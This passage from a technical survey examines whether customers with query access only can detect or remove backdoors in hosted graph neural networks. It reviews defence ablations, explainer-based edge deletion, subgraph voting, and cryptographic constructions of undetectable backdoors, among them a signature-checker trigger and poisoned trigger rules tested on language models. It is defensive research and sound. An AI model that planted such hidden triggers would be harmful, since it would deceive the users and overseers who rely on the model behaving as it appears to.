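White-box repairs rely on four operations. Customers lose some of them completely and can partly replace others.

| Operation | Use in white-box repair | What remains with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Read activations at every layer | Attention maps in GDetox and GraphNAD, relation maps in GraphNAD | At most the last layer's map, if the service returns an embedding for every node |
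| Back-propagate through the model | Weight updates, GCleaner's trigger search and heat maps | Rough estimates of input gradients, at the cost of many queries |
| Copy the model | Making the teacher | Training an imitation on the model's outputs |
| Save changed weights | Producing the repaired model | Nothing |

More queries don't recover the hidden layers, because a model's outputs don't determine them. In the earlier worked example of attention maps, the teacher's layer had two channels, with values (1, 1) for nodes A and B and (2, 0) for C and D. Doubling the first channel and halving the weights that the next layer applies to it leaves everything the model computes afterwards unchanged. But the attention map changes from (1, 2, 4, 2) to (2.5, 5, 16, 8), or after normalisation from (0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4) to about (0.13, 0.27, 0.85, 0.43). Two models can therefore give identical answers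 to every query and still have different attention maps.

Back-propagation computes gradients backwards from the output through every layer, which requires the weights. A defender without the weights can still estimate some gradients by changing the input slightly and recording how the output changes. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) does this for image models. *Model Inversion Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a version for the edges of a graph that needs only predicted labels and averages over many directions to reduce noise. GCleaner's search for a trigger might still work with such estimates, though slowly. A node in the Cora citation network has 1,433 features, so testing them one at a time takes 1,433 extra queries for one step of a search on one node. Repairing the model requires gradients with respect to the weights,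 which the defender can't estimate this way without being able to change the weights.

A defender without a copy of the hosted model could still run GDetox on an imitation of it, so lacking a copy is less of an obstacle than it seems. However, the hosted model would keep its backdoor.

Sui and colleagues acknowledge that a defender can't implement attention alignment with only final embeddings or logits, but they infer this from how the method works. They didn't test GDetox in a black-box setting and leave that problem to future work.

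### Removing attention alignment from GDetox

Sui and colleagues' ablations of GDetox come closer to measuring the effect of losing access to hidden layers. They used the GCBA attack, the version of the graph contrastive attack that starts from a clean encoder. One variant of GDetox dropped attention alignment, so the student matched the teacher only on final embeddings, through the BT loss. Another replaced both losses with distillation on logits.

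They report how much each change raised the attack success rate (ASR). Each total in the last two columns is that increase plus GDetox's own ASR under the same attack.

| Dataset | ASR with no defence (%) | ASR with GDetox (%) | Matching embeddings only (rise) | Matching logits only (rise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.19 | 0.37 | 34.69 (+34.32) | 46.53 (+46.16) |
| Citeseer | 88.29 | 3.65 | 55.26 (+51.61) | 40.11 (+36.46) |
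| PubMed | 81.64 | 2.25 | 69.52 (+67.27) | 43.68 (+41.43) |
| Flickr | 59.33 | 1.12 | 32.33 (+31.21) | 35.64 (+34.52) |

Both variants still weakened the backdoor on every dataset, but neither came near removing it. Matching embeddings kept 61 per cent of GDetox's reduction in ASR on Cora but only 15 per cent on PubMed. Matching logits was more consistent, keeping between 41 and 57 per cent. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the rises over five runs extended no more than about three points either way.

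Matching embeddings defended against backdoors better than matching logits on Cora and Flickr but worse on Citeseer and PubMed, even though an embedding contains more detail than the logits computed from it. Embedding matching reduced clean accuracy less, by 1.4 to 3.6 points, compared with 2.7 to 11.0 points for logit matching.

Other parts of GDetox mattered less for ASR. When Sui and colleagues replaced the adversarially trained teacher with a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored encoder, ASR rose by 9 to 17 points. Dropping the BT loss while keeping attention alignment raised ASR by at most 19 points, and lowered it slightly on Flickr.

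A separate experiment on Cora varied the weight of the attention loss. With the BT loss at its default weight of 0.5, ASR was 0.4 per cent at an attention weight of 1, 12.6 per cent at 0.5 and 33.2 per cent at 0.1. The last figure is close to the 34.7 per cent measured without attention alignment, so the ablation result is less likely to be an accident of one configuration.

The same experiment also suggests that the ablation somewhat understates how well embeddings work alone. With the attention weight still at 0.1, raising the BT weight from 0.5 to 2 lowered ASR from 33.2 to 17.3 per cent, at a clean accuracy of 80.7 per cent. The default BT weight was chosen to work alongside attention alignment, so a defender with only embeddings would presumably retune it. It is uncertain how much this would help, because ASR went back up to 29.9 per cent at a BT weight of 3.

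In a second ablation, on supervised classifiers of whole graphs, Zhang and colleagues removed the attention and relation losses from their method, GraphNAD. They kept only the ordinary classification loss on clean labels, which a defender can compute from the model's outputs.

| Losses in addition to classification | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.66 | 91.18 |
| Relations between layers | 10.31 | 90.00 |
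| Attention | 3.61 | 89.71 |
| Both | 0.62 | 97.50 |

Here too, training on outputs left a working backdoor, and adding the hidden layers produced most of the remaining improvement. The agreement between the two experiments carries some weight because they used different attacks and tasks, but that weight is limited because GDetox and GraphNAD are related methods that use the same degree-weighted attention map.

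### Why does matching logits fail?

Sui and colleagues blame labels, as they do for fine-tuning. Their version of logit distillation uses labelled downstream data, which they argue pulls the trigger's features towards the target class.

This account doesn't fit all the results. Matching embeddings uses no labels, yet it left a higher ASR than matching logits on Citeseer and PubMed. Labels didn't strengthen the backdoor overall either, since logit distillation roughly halved the ASR on three of the four datasets. In supervised models, fine-tuning on clean, labelled protein graphs also lowered ASR in every case that Zhang and colleagues report, though often not by much, and GraphNAD includes a loss on labels. Those models' backdoors came from poisoned labels, so clean labels may help more there than against GCBA.

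A simpler explanation is that clean inputs don't activate the backdoor, so the outputs on them contain little information about it. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) similarly suggests that in image encoders, the malicious part of the student stays dormant on clean images, so alignment has trouble correcting it. This would affect embeddings as well as logits, as the GDetox ablations show. It would also explain why attention maps help, since their exponent enlarges small differences in the hidden layers. Of the six distillation losses that Han and colleagues compared, the attention-based ones worked best.

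The explanations aren't mutually exclusive, and the ablation can't separate them because it changed the signal and introduced labels at the same time. Logit matching without labels would be a better test.

### How close the ablations come to black-box access

The ablations remove GDetox's access to information from the hidden layers, which is only one of the things a customer lacks. In both variants, the defender still copies the encoder, back-propagates through it and saves new weights, so neither is a black-box defence.

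In some respects, the results overstate how well a customer could defend a model. GDetox's teacher is a copy that the defender has already made less vulnerable, but a customer who can only query the hosted model has to use the original as the teacher.

The student's starting weights bias the results the other way. GDetox's student begins as the backdoored encoder, whereas a customer training a replacement model could start from random weights. Han and colleagues tested this choice on image encoders attacked with BadEncoder, which changes an encoder's weights. The average ASR before any defence was 99.2 per cent. After distillation from a fine-tuned teacher, it was 27.5 per cent for students that started as the poisoned encoder, 17.5 per cent for students that started from random weights, and 15.3 per cent for students that first trained on a little clean data. Clean accuracy was between 68.8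 and 70.2 per cent for all of these students. Against a second attack, which only poisons the training images, students that started as the poisoned encoder did almost as well as those that first trained on clean data (9.3 against 8.9 per cent).

Those students matched their teacher's attention at every layer, so they aren't evidence about learning from outputs alone. But they suggest that part of the ASR left in the GDetox ablations comes from the student's own earlier training. The figures of 32 to 70 per cent therefore don't set a lower or upper limit on what a customer could achieve, and they come from a single attack. They support only the narrower claim that losing access to the hidden layers, with everything else about GDetox unchanged, reduces its effect by roughly half, and sometimes by much more.

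### Deleting edges instead of changing weights

If a trigger works through a few edges, a defender could delete those edges without changing the model. Sui and colleagues' best evidence for this approach is their edge-deletion experiment with GNNExplainer, which gave similar results on Cora and three other datasets. The experiment used the GRBA attack, which tailors a trigger to each sample and inserts it into the encoder's training data.

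| Dataset | ASR before deletion (%) | After deleting the highest-ranked edges (%) | After deleting random edges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 72.32 | 8.14 | 69.27 |
| Citeseer | 83.37 | 10.42 | 80.15 |
| PubMed | 77.99 | 6.38 | 74.81 |
| Flickr | 38.89 | 7.12 | 36.47 |

In these results, ASR fell to between 6 and 10 per cent without any change to the encoder's weights. That is far below what GDetox achieved without attention alignment. The comparison is loose because the ablations used GCBA, but it counts against the idea that a defence needs access to hidden layers and suggests that locating the trigger may be enough.

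The trigger's effect is also local. On Cora, the ASR was 72.3 per cent for nodes one edge away from the trigger, 35.6 per cent at two edges and 22.1 per cent at three, so a defender can concentrate on the edges nearest a given node.

However, the experiment measured ASR only on graphs that contained a trigger. A real defender doesn't know which graphs those are and would have to prune every input. GNNExplainer ranks edges by their importance to a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. On a clean node, the highest-ranked edges often support the right answer. Sui and colleagues don't report how deleting them affects clean accuracy.

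They do report it for a different filter, a small network that scores nodes and edges and prunes the suspicious ones. The network learns, without labels, to keep the representations of the original and pruned graphs similar. Against GRBA on Cora it reduced ASR to 7.4 per cent, but clean accuracy was 73.2 per cent, ten points lower than with no defence. On the other datasets it left an ASR of 6 to 8 per cent and lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. Sui and colleagues write that the filter's ASR is lower than GDetox's, but it is higher in their figures for all four datasets. Pruning without knowing where the trigger is can thus work fairly well against the attack but still make the model much less accurate for ordinary users.

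Detection can also miss part of a trigger. PRAETORIAN, the defence in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, finds 91 per cent of trigger nodes with access to the whole poisoned training graph. Its developers consider deletion alone insufficient against stealthy triggers that resemble ordinary nodes, so they also train the classifier to unlearn the link between the trigger and the target label. A customer who sees only the model's outputs can't retrain the classifier this way.

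### Can a customer run the explainer?

As Sui and colleagues ran it, the edge-deletion test was not output-only. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, give each edge an adjustable number and convert it to a strength between 0 and 1. The explainer then looks for the strengths that best preserve the model's prediction y:

minimise over M: −log P( y | A ⊙ σ(M), X ).

Here A is the table of edges, X the node features and M the table of adjustable numbers. The function σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. A penalty keeps the explanation small. The important edges are those that still have high strengths at the end.

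Ying and colleagues solve this by gradient descent, which requires back-propagating through the trained model to the edge strengths. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) gives the same update rule for this type of explainer in general. The method also needs a model that accepts fractional edges. In the row A–B–C–D from the start, where A has the feature 1 and B has 3, giving the edge A–B a strength of 0.5 makes A's new value (1 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 ≈ 1.67 instead of 2. A hosted service that takes a list of edges can't accept a strength of 0.5.

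An explainer described as black-box may still need more than query access. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) lists GNNExplainer among the methods that treat the model as a black box and need only its inputs and outputs. GNNExplainer doesn't inspect hidden layers or individual weights, but its optimisation uses gradients. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) classifies methods that require access to gradients as white-box, which is the more useful criterion for a customer with only query access.

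Other explainers need no gradients. ZORRO adds nodes or features one at a time, keeping whichever best preserves the original prediction when random noise replaces everything else. GraphSVX, which Kakkad and colleagues describe, hides random combinations of nodes and features, records the model's outputs and fits a linear regression to them. The coefficients show how much each node or feature matters. SubgraphX searches over whole subgraphs and scores each by its contribution to the prediction.

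An explanation made without gradients isn't necessarily worse. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* compares explainers by how far the predicted probability falls when the parts they rank as important are removed. SubgraphX, which doesn't need gradients, caused a larger fall than GNNExplainer, which does, on all six datasets when both selected the same share of the graph. On a set of molecules, the fall was 0.45 for SubgraphX, 0.11 for GNNExplainer and 0.12 for random selection. On the one node-classification dataset, the gap was small, 0.32 against 0.29. SubgraphX takes more computation, which for a customer means more queries. These models had no backdoors, so the comparison doesn't show which explainer is better at finding a trigger. Sui and colleagues didn't repeat their edge-deletion test with a gradient-free method.

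For a small neighbourhood, a customer who can edit the graph might not need an explainer. The average Cora node has four neighbours, so deleting each of its edges in turn takes four extra queries, and a large change in the logits would suggest which edge joins a trigger to the node. This is still practical on Flickr, where the average is about 20. It works best when one edge carries most of the trigger's influence. As *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* points out, an attacker can instead spread that influence over many trigger nodes, each with little effect, so deleting any single edge might not change the prediction much.

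## What theory says about detecting or removing backdoors by queries

Deleting edges or filtering inputs may stop the triggers researchers have tested, but an attacker can design new ones. Cryptographers have asked more generally whether any test based on queries can detect a backdoor, and whether a defender can disable a backdoor without detecting it. Their theorems cover every efficient test, or every attack of a given kind. None of the theorems is specific to graph models, so applying them to graphs requires further argument.

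### What makes a backdoor undetectable?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a backdoor as two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, replaces honest training and produces a model and a secret key. The second, Activate, uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the output the attacker wants.

A tester then receives query access to a model, without knowing whether it came from honest training or from Backdoor, and answers "backdoored" or "clean". The backdoor is black-box undetectable if, for every tester that runs in polynomial time,

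| P("backdoored", given a model from Backdoor) − P("backdoored", given an honest model) | ≤ negl(n).

Here n is a security parameter, such as the length of the key, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other inverse power of n. The tester can make many queries and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, but can't try all 2ⁿ possible keys. Always answering "backdoored" doesn't help, because the tester would be wrong about every honest model.

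### Hiding a backdoor behind a signature

A simple version of the construction uses a checksum. The attacker divides the input's entries into n groups and picks a secret bit for each. The bit determines whether the group needs an odd or even number of non-negative entries to pass. If all groups pass, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise, it gives the original model's output. An input passes by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which for n = 128 is about 3 in 10³⁹. The attacker can make any input pass by flipping at most one sign per group.

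A tester has practically no chance of triggering the backdoor by querying the model. But anyone who reads the weights or collects enough triggered inputs can find the secret bits.

A digital signature scheme solves the second problem and part of the first. It has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. The attacker builds the public key into the model and keeps the secret key. The input has three parts: w, which is most of it, a single bit y, and a block σ with room for a signature. If h is the original model, the backdoored model outputs

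(−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To get the output −1, the attacker leaves w unchanged, sets y to 1 and writes the signature of (w, 1) into σ. With an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits.

The backdoor is undetectable because the two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, which a tester would have to forge. Efficient testers can do this only with negligible probability, so they get the same answers from both models. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Most of modern cryptography also depends on this assumption.

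Reading the weights doesn't help anyone forge a signature either, but it might reveal that the model contains a signature checker. A white-box defender who recognised the checker could remove it or use it to screen inputs, but a customer with only query access can do neither.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that the backdoor is non-replicable, which means that someone who can request triggered versions of any inputs is no better at producing a new one than someone who has only the model. In the proof, the person without examples puts their own public key into the model and signs the requests themselves. Any new adversarial input this produces can't contain a valid signature, so it must exploit a natural weakness of the original model, which can be found without examples of the backdoor. Triggered inputs that a defender collects after an attack therefore don't help to produce others.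 GCleaner's trigger search might find a natural weakness of such a model, but not the planted trigger.

Fine-tuning might not help either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, adding one layer and modestly increasing its size, so that gradient descent on any loss leaves it unchanged. GDetox and similar repairs would have no effect on such a network, although a defender would probably notice that training didn't change it.

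The theorem covers any training procedure, but the proof treats the input as a long string of bits. In a graph, an attacker could put the signature into the features of one node. A common type of signature has 512 bits, which would fit among the 1,433 features of a Cora node, but fitting it into a small molecule would require changing most of the molecule. The attacker also has to write the signature checker directly into the model, so the attack is a realistic threat from a dishonest host, but less so from someone who can only poison an honest host's training data.

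### Reading the weights is not a universal cure

Some backdoors remain undetectable even if the host gives the customer the model's weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues construct one for networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting the backdoor would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers assume to be hard. It is easy to copy, though, because the attacker activates it by adding the same secret vector to any input.

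*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) combines white-box undetectability with non-replicability. The result applies to any training method, provided the owner obfuscates the network before releasing it, for instance to protect trade secrets. It assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. Known methods for this are still far too slow for practical use.

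*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the most recent result, shows that backdoors can be hard to detect even for testers with unlimited computing time. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m. A tester's advantage in telling a backdoored network from a clean one is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so it would be roughly 10 per cent for a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers into 100.

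With this backdoor, adding a secret vector to an input produces a very different input with almost the same output, so an attacker could give a strange input almost the same embedding as an ordinary one. The backdoor doesn't force a chosen label. In a test on clothing images, an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original in embedding space than another boot was. Graph models seldom meet the condition on the first layer, because they usually learn that layer's weights.

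| Construction | Models it covers | What the attacker tampers with | Hidden from | Can observers copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | Any classifier | The finished model | Testers with queries | No |
| Random features (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | Networks with one hidden layer of random features | Random numbers used in training | Efficient testers with the weights | Yes |
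| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks obfuscated before release | The model before obfuscation | Efficient testers with the weights | No |
| Random compression (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Random numbers in the first layer | All testers with the weights, up to a small advantage | Yes |

An undetectable backdoor may not be useful to the attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that people without the key to the 2022 random-features backdoor, which is based on lattice problems, can efficiently find adversarial inputs at least as strong as the attacker's. The undetectability results rule out a detector that works on every model, but they don't contradict the success of white-box repairs such as GDetox against attacks that use no cryptography.

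### Averaging over nearby inputs

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the model's outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation s, the averages for two inputs x and x′ differ by at most

(e√2 / s) · ‖x − x′‖.

With s = 10, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 1 can change the averaged output by at most about 0.38, whatever the attacker has done to the model. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the size of the input, but it can be large. Estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 1,000 queries.

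More noise gives more protection but makes ordinary predictions worse. An attacker who knows s can also use a larger trigger. GraphProt's certificate has a similar limitation because it covers only triggers below a stated size.

Averaging also fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers all around one chosen input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that screens tax returns and always approves those of people on a secret list. Adding a little noise to one of these returns would only produce more wrong answers. The paper's method therefore queries the model at random points across the whole range of possible inputs.

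### Getting the right answer from random queries

Suppose the correct output for an input x between 0 and 100 is f(x) = 3x mod 101, the remainder after dividing 3x by 101. A backdoored model computes this correctly except at x = 7, where it returns 0 instead of 21. To find f(7) without relying on the model's answer at 7, the defender picks a random number r, queries the model at 7 + r and at r, and subtracts. This works because f(7 + r) − f(r) = f(7), with all arithmetic modulo 101.

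| r | Model's answer at 7 + r | Model's answer at r | Difference, mod 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| 90 | 89 | 68 | 21 |
| 0 | 0 (backdoor) | 0 | 0 |

The third attempt triggers the backdoor, which happens only when r is 0 or 7, about 2 per cent of the time. The defender takes the majority answer, 21. Even if the attacker has corrupted 5 per cent of inputs, each attempt fails at most 10 per cent of the time, and the majority of 15 attempts is wrong at most about once in 30,000 times.

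A function is randomly self-reducible if its value at any input can be computed from its values at random inputs, each uniformly distributed on its own. The attacker can choose which input to corrupt, but the defender can query the model at these random inputs instead, and the model will probably answer each one correctly. Because this property depends only on the correct answers, the defender doesn't need to know how the attacker built the model. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1980s to correct programs that fail on some inputs.

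Real-valued features need a different procedure because x + r may fall outside the permitted range. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues pick two random points on a line through x so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the range. If the true function is linear, the defender can extend the line through the model's two outputs to get the value at x. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of corrupted points.

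This local method corrects one answer at a time. It needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features. But the random points tend to lie far from x, so small errors in the model's answers become large errors in the result. For a tolerance of δ with n features, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For Cora, which has 1,433 features, that is 1/28,660 of the error the defender will tolerate.

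For polynomials of degree d, the method uses d + 1 points on each line, and the errors grow much faster. With 1,433 features and degree 2, the bound requires the model to be hundreds of billions of times as accurate as the corrected answer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that roughly this kind of error growth is unavoidable in a closely related setting, where the defender must approximate the true function itself.

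### Replacing the whole model

Their global method produces a clean replacement model. It applies to functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs. For example,

0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₁x₃ − 0.5·x₂x₃

equals x₁ when x₃ is 1, and x₂ when x₃ is −1. A function is "Fourier-heavy" if none of its nonzero weights is very small. Here every weight has size 0.5.

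If a suspect model is accurate enough, it must have nearly the same weights as the true function. For this example, the theorem allows a mean squared error of about 0.007, which keeps the two models' weights within 0.17 of each other. Products in the true function then have weights of at least 0.33 in the suspect model, and all others have weights of at most 0.17. The defender queries the suspect model using an algorithm by Goldreich and Levin to find the products with large weights, then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from clean labelled data.

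The attacker has almost no influence over the result, because every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of products. The replacement may still be wrong on any particular input, but the attacker won't have chosen its mistakes. Building it can also take much less computation than training a new model without the suspect one, since finding the relevant products from labelled examples alone is often the hard part.

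Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the labels have no structure, a defender who makes q queries and uses k labelled examples could do equally well with no queries and a number of labelled examples proportional to k + q. They also show that no method can beat learning from scratch for every possible distribution of inputs. The defender therefore has to know something about the true function and the inputs.

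### Does graph classification meet the conditions?

Accuracy is the easiest condition to check because it requires only some clean labelled examples. For classifiers, the global theorem allows an error rate of at most (τ/12)², where τ is the size of the smallest nonzero weight. Since τ can't exceed 1, the suspect model must be more than 99 per cent accurate even in the best case. Many of the graph models in the earlier experiments fall well short of this. For example, their accuracy was about 71 per cent on Twitter and 83 per cent on Cora.

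The theorems also assume uniformly distributed inputs, but real graphs aren't distributed that way. In a uniformly random graph, about half of all pairs of nodes are connected, whereas the average Cora node has four neighbours. Most random graphs aren't possible molecules. The defender would have to query the model on graphs unlike its training data, where even a model without a backdoor may give meaningless outputs.

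Suppose a model handled random graphs well and its task was to detect a certain small subgraph, such as a toxic chemical group. Nearly every large uniformly random graph contains any given small subgraph, so the correct label would almost always be "yes". A replacement model that always answered "yes" could then satisfy the theorem but be useless for real molecules.

Some graph quantities have the right algebraic form. The number of edges is a linear function of the entries in the edge table, and the number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3. But class labels usually depend on such counts through thresholds, if at all, and the error growth would be even worse for degree 3 than for degree 2.

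Linear functions of node features on a fixed graph are a better candidate. In the averaging example with four nodes in a row, A's value after two rounds is 5/12 of its own feature, plus 5/12 of B's and 1/6 of C's. If a true risk score had this form, a customer could correct the model's answers by changing the features and leaving the edges alone. That could help against triggers hidden in features, like SPEAR's, but not against an added subgraph, which would still be there in every query.

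The customer must also be able to submit their own graphs, which the merchant in the earlier example can't do. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether common kinds of real-world data have enough structure. For graph classification, the conditions seem unlikely to hold except in special cases.

### Poisoned labels can't install a cryptographic trigger

The signature backdoor requires an attacker who edits the model. Many attacks on graph models only poison the training data, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this limits what the attacker can hide.

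Kaneko considers the rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. In a poisoning attack, the training procedure takes examples labelled according to this rule and produces a model whose backdoor activates on triggers. The central lemma is that such a procedure is an algorithm for learning the rule. To predict whether a new input is a trigger, one can train a model on the labelled examples, submit the input to it, and see whether the backdoor activates. If the backdoor misses 4 per cent of triggers and activates on 1 per cent of other inputs, the predictions have the same error rates.

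It follows that poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct any rule that poisoning can install by running the same training procedure. Keeping a key secret doesn't prevent this, because the key can affect the model only through the labels.

The earlier paper *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly. It proves that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defence exists for that class. It also uses indistinguishability obfuscation to show that no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits in general. This second result doesn't apply under Kaneko's restriction to poisoned labels, because the attacker doesn't choose the function.

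Kaneko tested the theory on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one experiment, the trigger rule checked whether the number at a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy on new inputs, and the defenders reconstructed it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy.

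In the other experiment, the rule used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights and arithmetic modulo 1,024. Learning this kind of rule is a hard problem in cryptography when the sequences are long enough, and gradient-based training fails on it even with only 16 numbers. The attackers' models memorised much of their training data but did no better than chance on new inputs. The defenders did no better than chance either, so the attack and the defence both failed, as the theory predicts.

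The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It assumes a white-box defender who already has labelled trigger examples and knows the training procedure. It also excludes attackers who change weights, tamper with randomness or optimise the poisoned inputs against the trigger rule.

Among the graph attacks described earlier, SBA fits the theorem best because it works through altered labels. The theorem as stated does not cover GTA, which edits the encoder's weights, or the graph contrastive attack, which changes no labels. Neither of these two attacks is cryptographic, however, because both rely on ordinary training and neither was designed to make its trigger computationally hard to learn.

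Rerunning the training procedure doesn't use the suspect model's weights, so a customer with query access could in principle do it if they had enough triggered graphs and knew how the host trained the model. They could then use the reconstructed rule to screen inputs. Customers will seldom have enough triggered graphs or know how the model was trained, and Kaneko's experiments don't include graphs, or defenders who lack access to the weights.

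### Easy to learn but hard to find

A trigger that is easy to learn from examples can be very hard to find without them. Suppose a backdoor activates when 40 of a node's binary features match a secret pattern. All triggered nodes share the pattern, so a defender with a modest number of examples could work it out. Without examples, even a tester who knew which 40 features to try would have only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of guessing the pattern with each query. Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out a poisoned backdoor of this kind, which would be practically undetectable by queries even though it uses no cryptography.

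Kaneko's second language-model experiment suggests how hard it is to find examples. The trigger rule required up to ten particular strings to appear together. Given correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. When the defender had to search the model's internals for likely triggers, the defense still worked for up to eight strings with more examples, but mostly failed for ten. A customer could label candidate inputs by querying the model, since the output shows whether the backdoor has activated, but the search that proposed the candidates used white-box access.

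Poisoned graph models may be easier to test than the 40-feature example suggests, because training doesn't always teach a model one exact pattern. SBA also worked when the trigger varied from graph to graph. A tester would then need to find only one of many working subgraphs, and might see the logits shift for subgraphs that only partly resemble the trigger. With a signature checker, the tester gets no such hints, because a nearly valid signature has no effect.

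A customer who suspects the host of dishonesty therefore can't establish by queries that a model is clean, however many they make. If the host is honest and the training data were poisoned through their labels, the proofs imply no cryptographic barrier to reconstructing the trigger rule, but they give no method for finding the first triggered graph. Methods that remove a backdoor without finding it would avoid this problem, but they depend on a structure that graph labels probably lack. Defences for hosted graph models have to rely on other assumptions, such as that the trigger is small or looks unusual, and whether these hold depends on the attack.

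## Trials of trigger filtering and subgraph voting

If a trigger is small, most small pieces of the graph will contain little or none of it, so a defender can cut a suspicious graph into pieces, run the model on each one and take the majority label. *GraphProt* combines this vote with a filter that first deletes nodes that look unusual.

*Defense-as-a-Service* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, describes a defense meant for a security company that acts as an intermediary between a model's owner and its public users. The company receives each user's graph, queries the model several times and returns one answer.

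### How GraphProt works

The filter splits the nodes into two groups twice, once by their edges and once by their features. Spectral clustering uses only the edges and finds two groups with few connections between them. A Gaussian mixture model uses only the features. Because a trigger is usually a small part of the graph, the defender treats the smaller group in each split as suspicious and deletes only the nodes that appear in both smaller groups.

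Suppose 5 of a graph's 16 nodes belong to a trigger. The edge-based clustering flags all five trigger nodes and one ordinary node, and the feature-based clustering flags four trigger nodes and two other ordinary nodes. The defender deletes the four trigger nodes that both clusterings flag, leaving one in the graph. Each clustering also produces a smaller group when the graph is clean, so the filter can delete ordinary nodes too. Requiring both clusterings to agree limits this damage, but the filter may miss a trigger that is unusual only in its edges or only in its features.

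The defender then draws K subgraphs from what is left, in one of three ways:

- Random sampling picks a fixed share p of the nodes and keeps the edges among them.
- Topology sampling divides the nodes into clusters by their edges and picks one node at random from each. The number of clusters is the number of nodes divided by K, rounded down.
- Topology-feature sampling does the same, then keeps a random share r of the feature dimensions and sets the rest to zero.

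Topology sampling spreads the chosen nodes over the graph. If the trigger's nodes are densely connected to each other, they tend to fall into the same cluster, and the sample will include only one of them.

Finally, the model f labels each subgraph Gₖ, and the defender returns the most common label:

g(G) = the class y that maximises Σₖ I( f(Gₖ) = y ),

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The class with the lower index wins a tie.

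The vote uses only the predicted class of each subgraph, so it works with a service that returns only labels. Counting labels also limits the influence of any one subgraph more than averaging logits does. A subgraph that contains most of the trigger might get an extremely high score for the target class, and that score could outweigh several ordinary ones in an average, but the subgraph counts as only one vote.

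### How often does a sample miss the trigger?

Graphs in the AIDS molecule dataset have 15.69 nodes on average, and GraphProt samples 20 per cent of a graph's nodes by default, so it draws three nodes from a graph of 16. If 5 of the 16 belong to the trigger and nodes are drawn with replacement, a sample has a (11/16)³ ≈ 32 per cent chance of containing no trigger nodes and a 3 × (5/16) × (11/16)² ≈ 44 per cent chance of containing exactly one. About 77 per cent of samples therefore contain at most one trigger node.

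| Trigger nodes (of 16) | Nodes drawn | Samples with no trigger node (%) | Samples with at most one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 32 | 77 |
| 8 | 3 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 39 |

The vote's accuracy depends on how much of the trigger the backdoor needs. If it takes at least two trigger nodes to activate the backdoor, and the model labels all other samples correctly, a majority of five votes is right about 91 per cent of the time. If a single trigger node is enough, the majority is right only about 20 per cent of the time, and adding votes would lower that figure because most samples contain a trigger node. GraphProt therefore relies on the assumption that the backdoor stays inactive when a sample contains only a fragment of the trigger, which the defender can't check.

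Small samples also lose most of the graph's structure. In a chain of 16 atoms, three atoms chosen at random include no bonded pair about 65 per cent of the time, so the model must classify the molecule from three separate atoms. This would break up a trigger that works through its edges, but it would also remove any bond information needed for a correct prediction.

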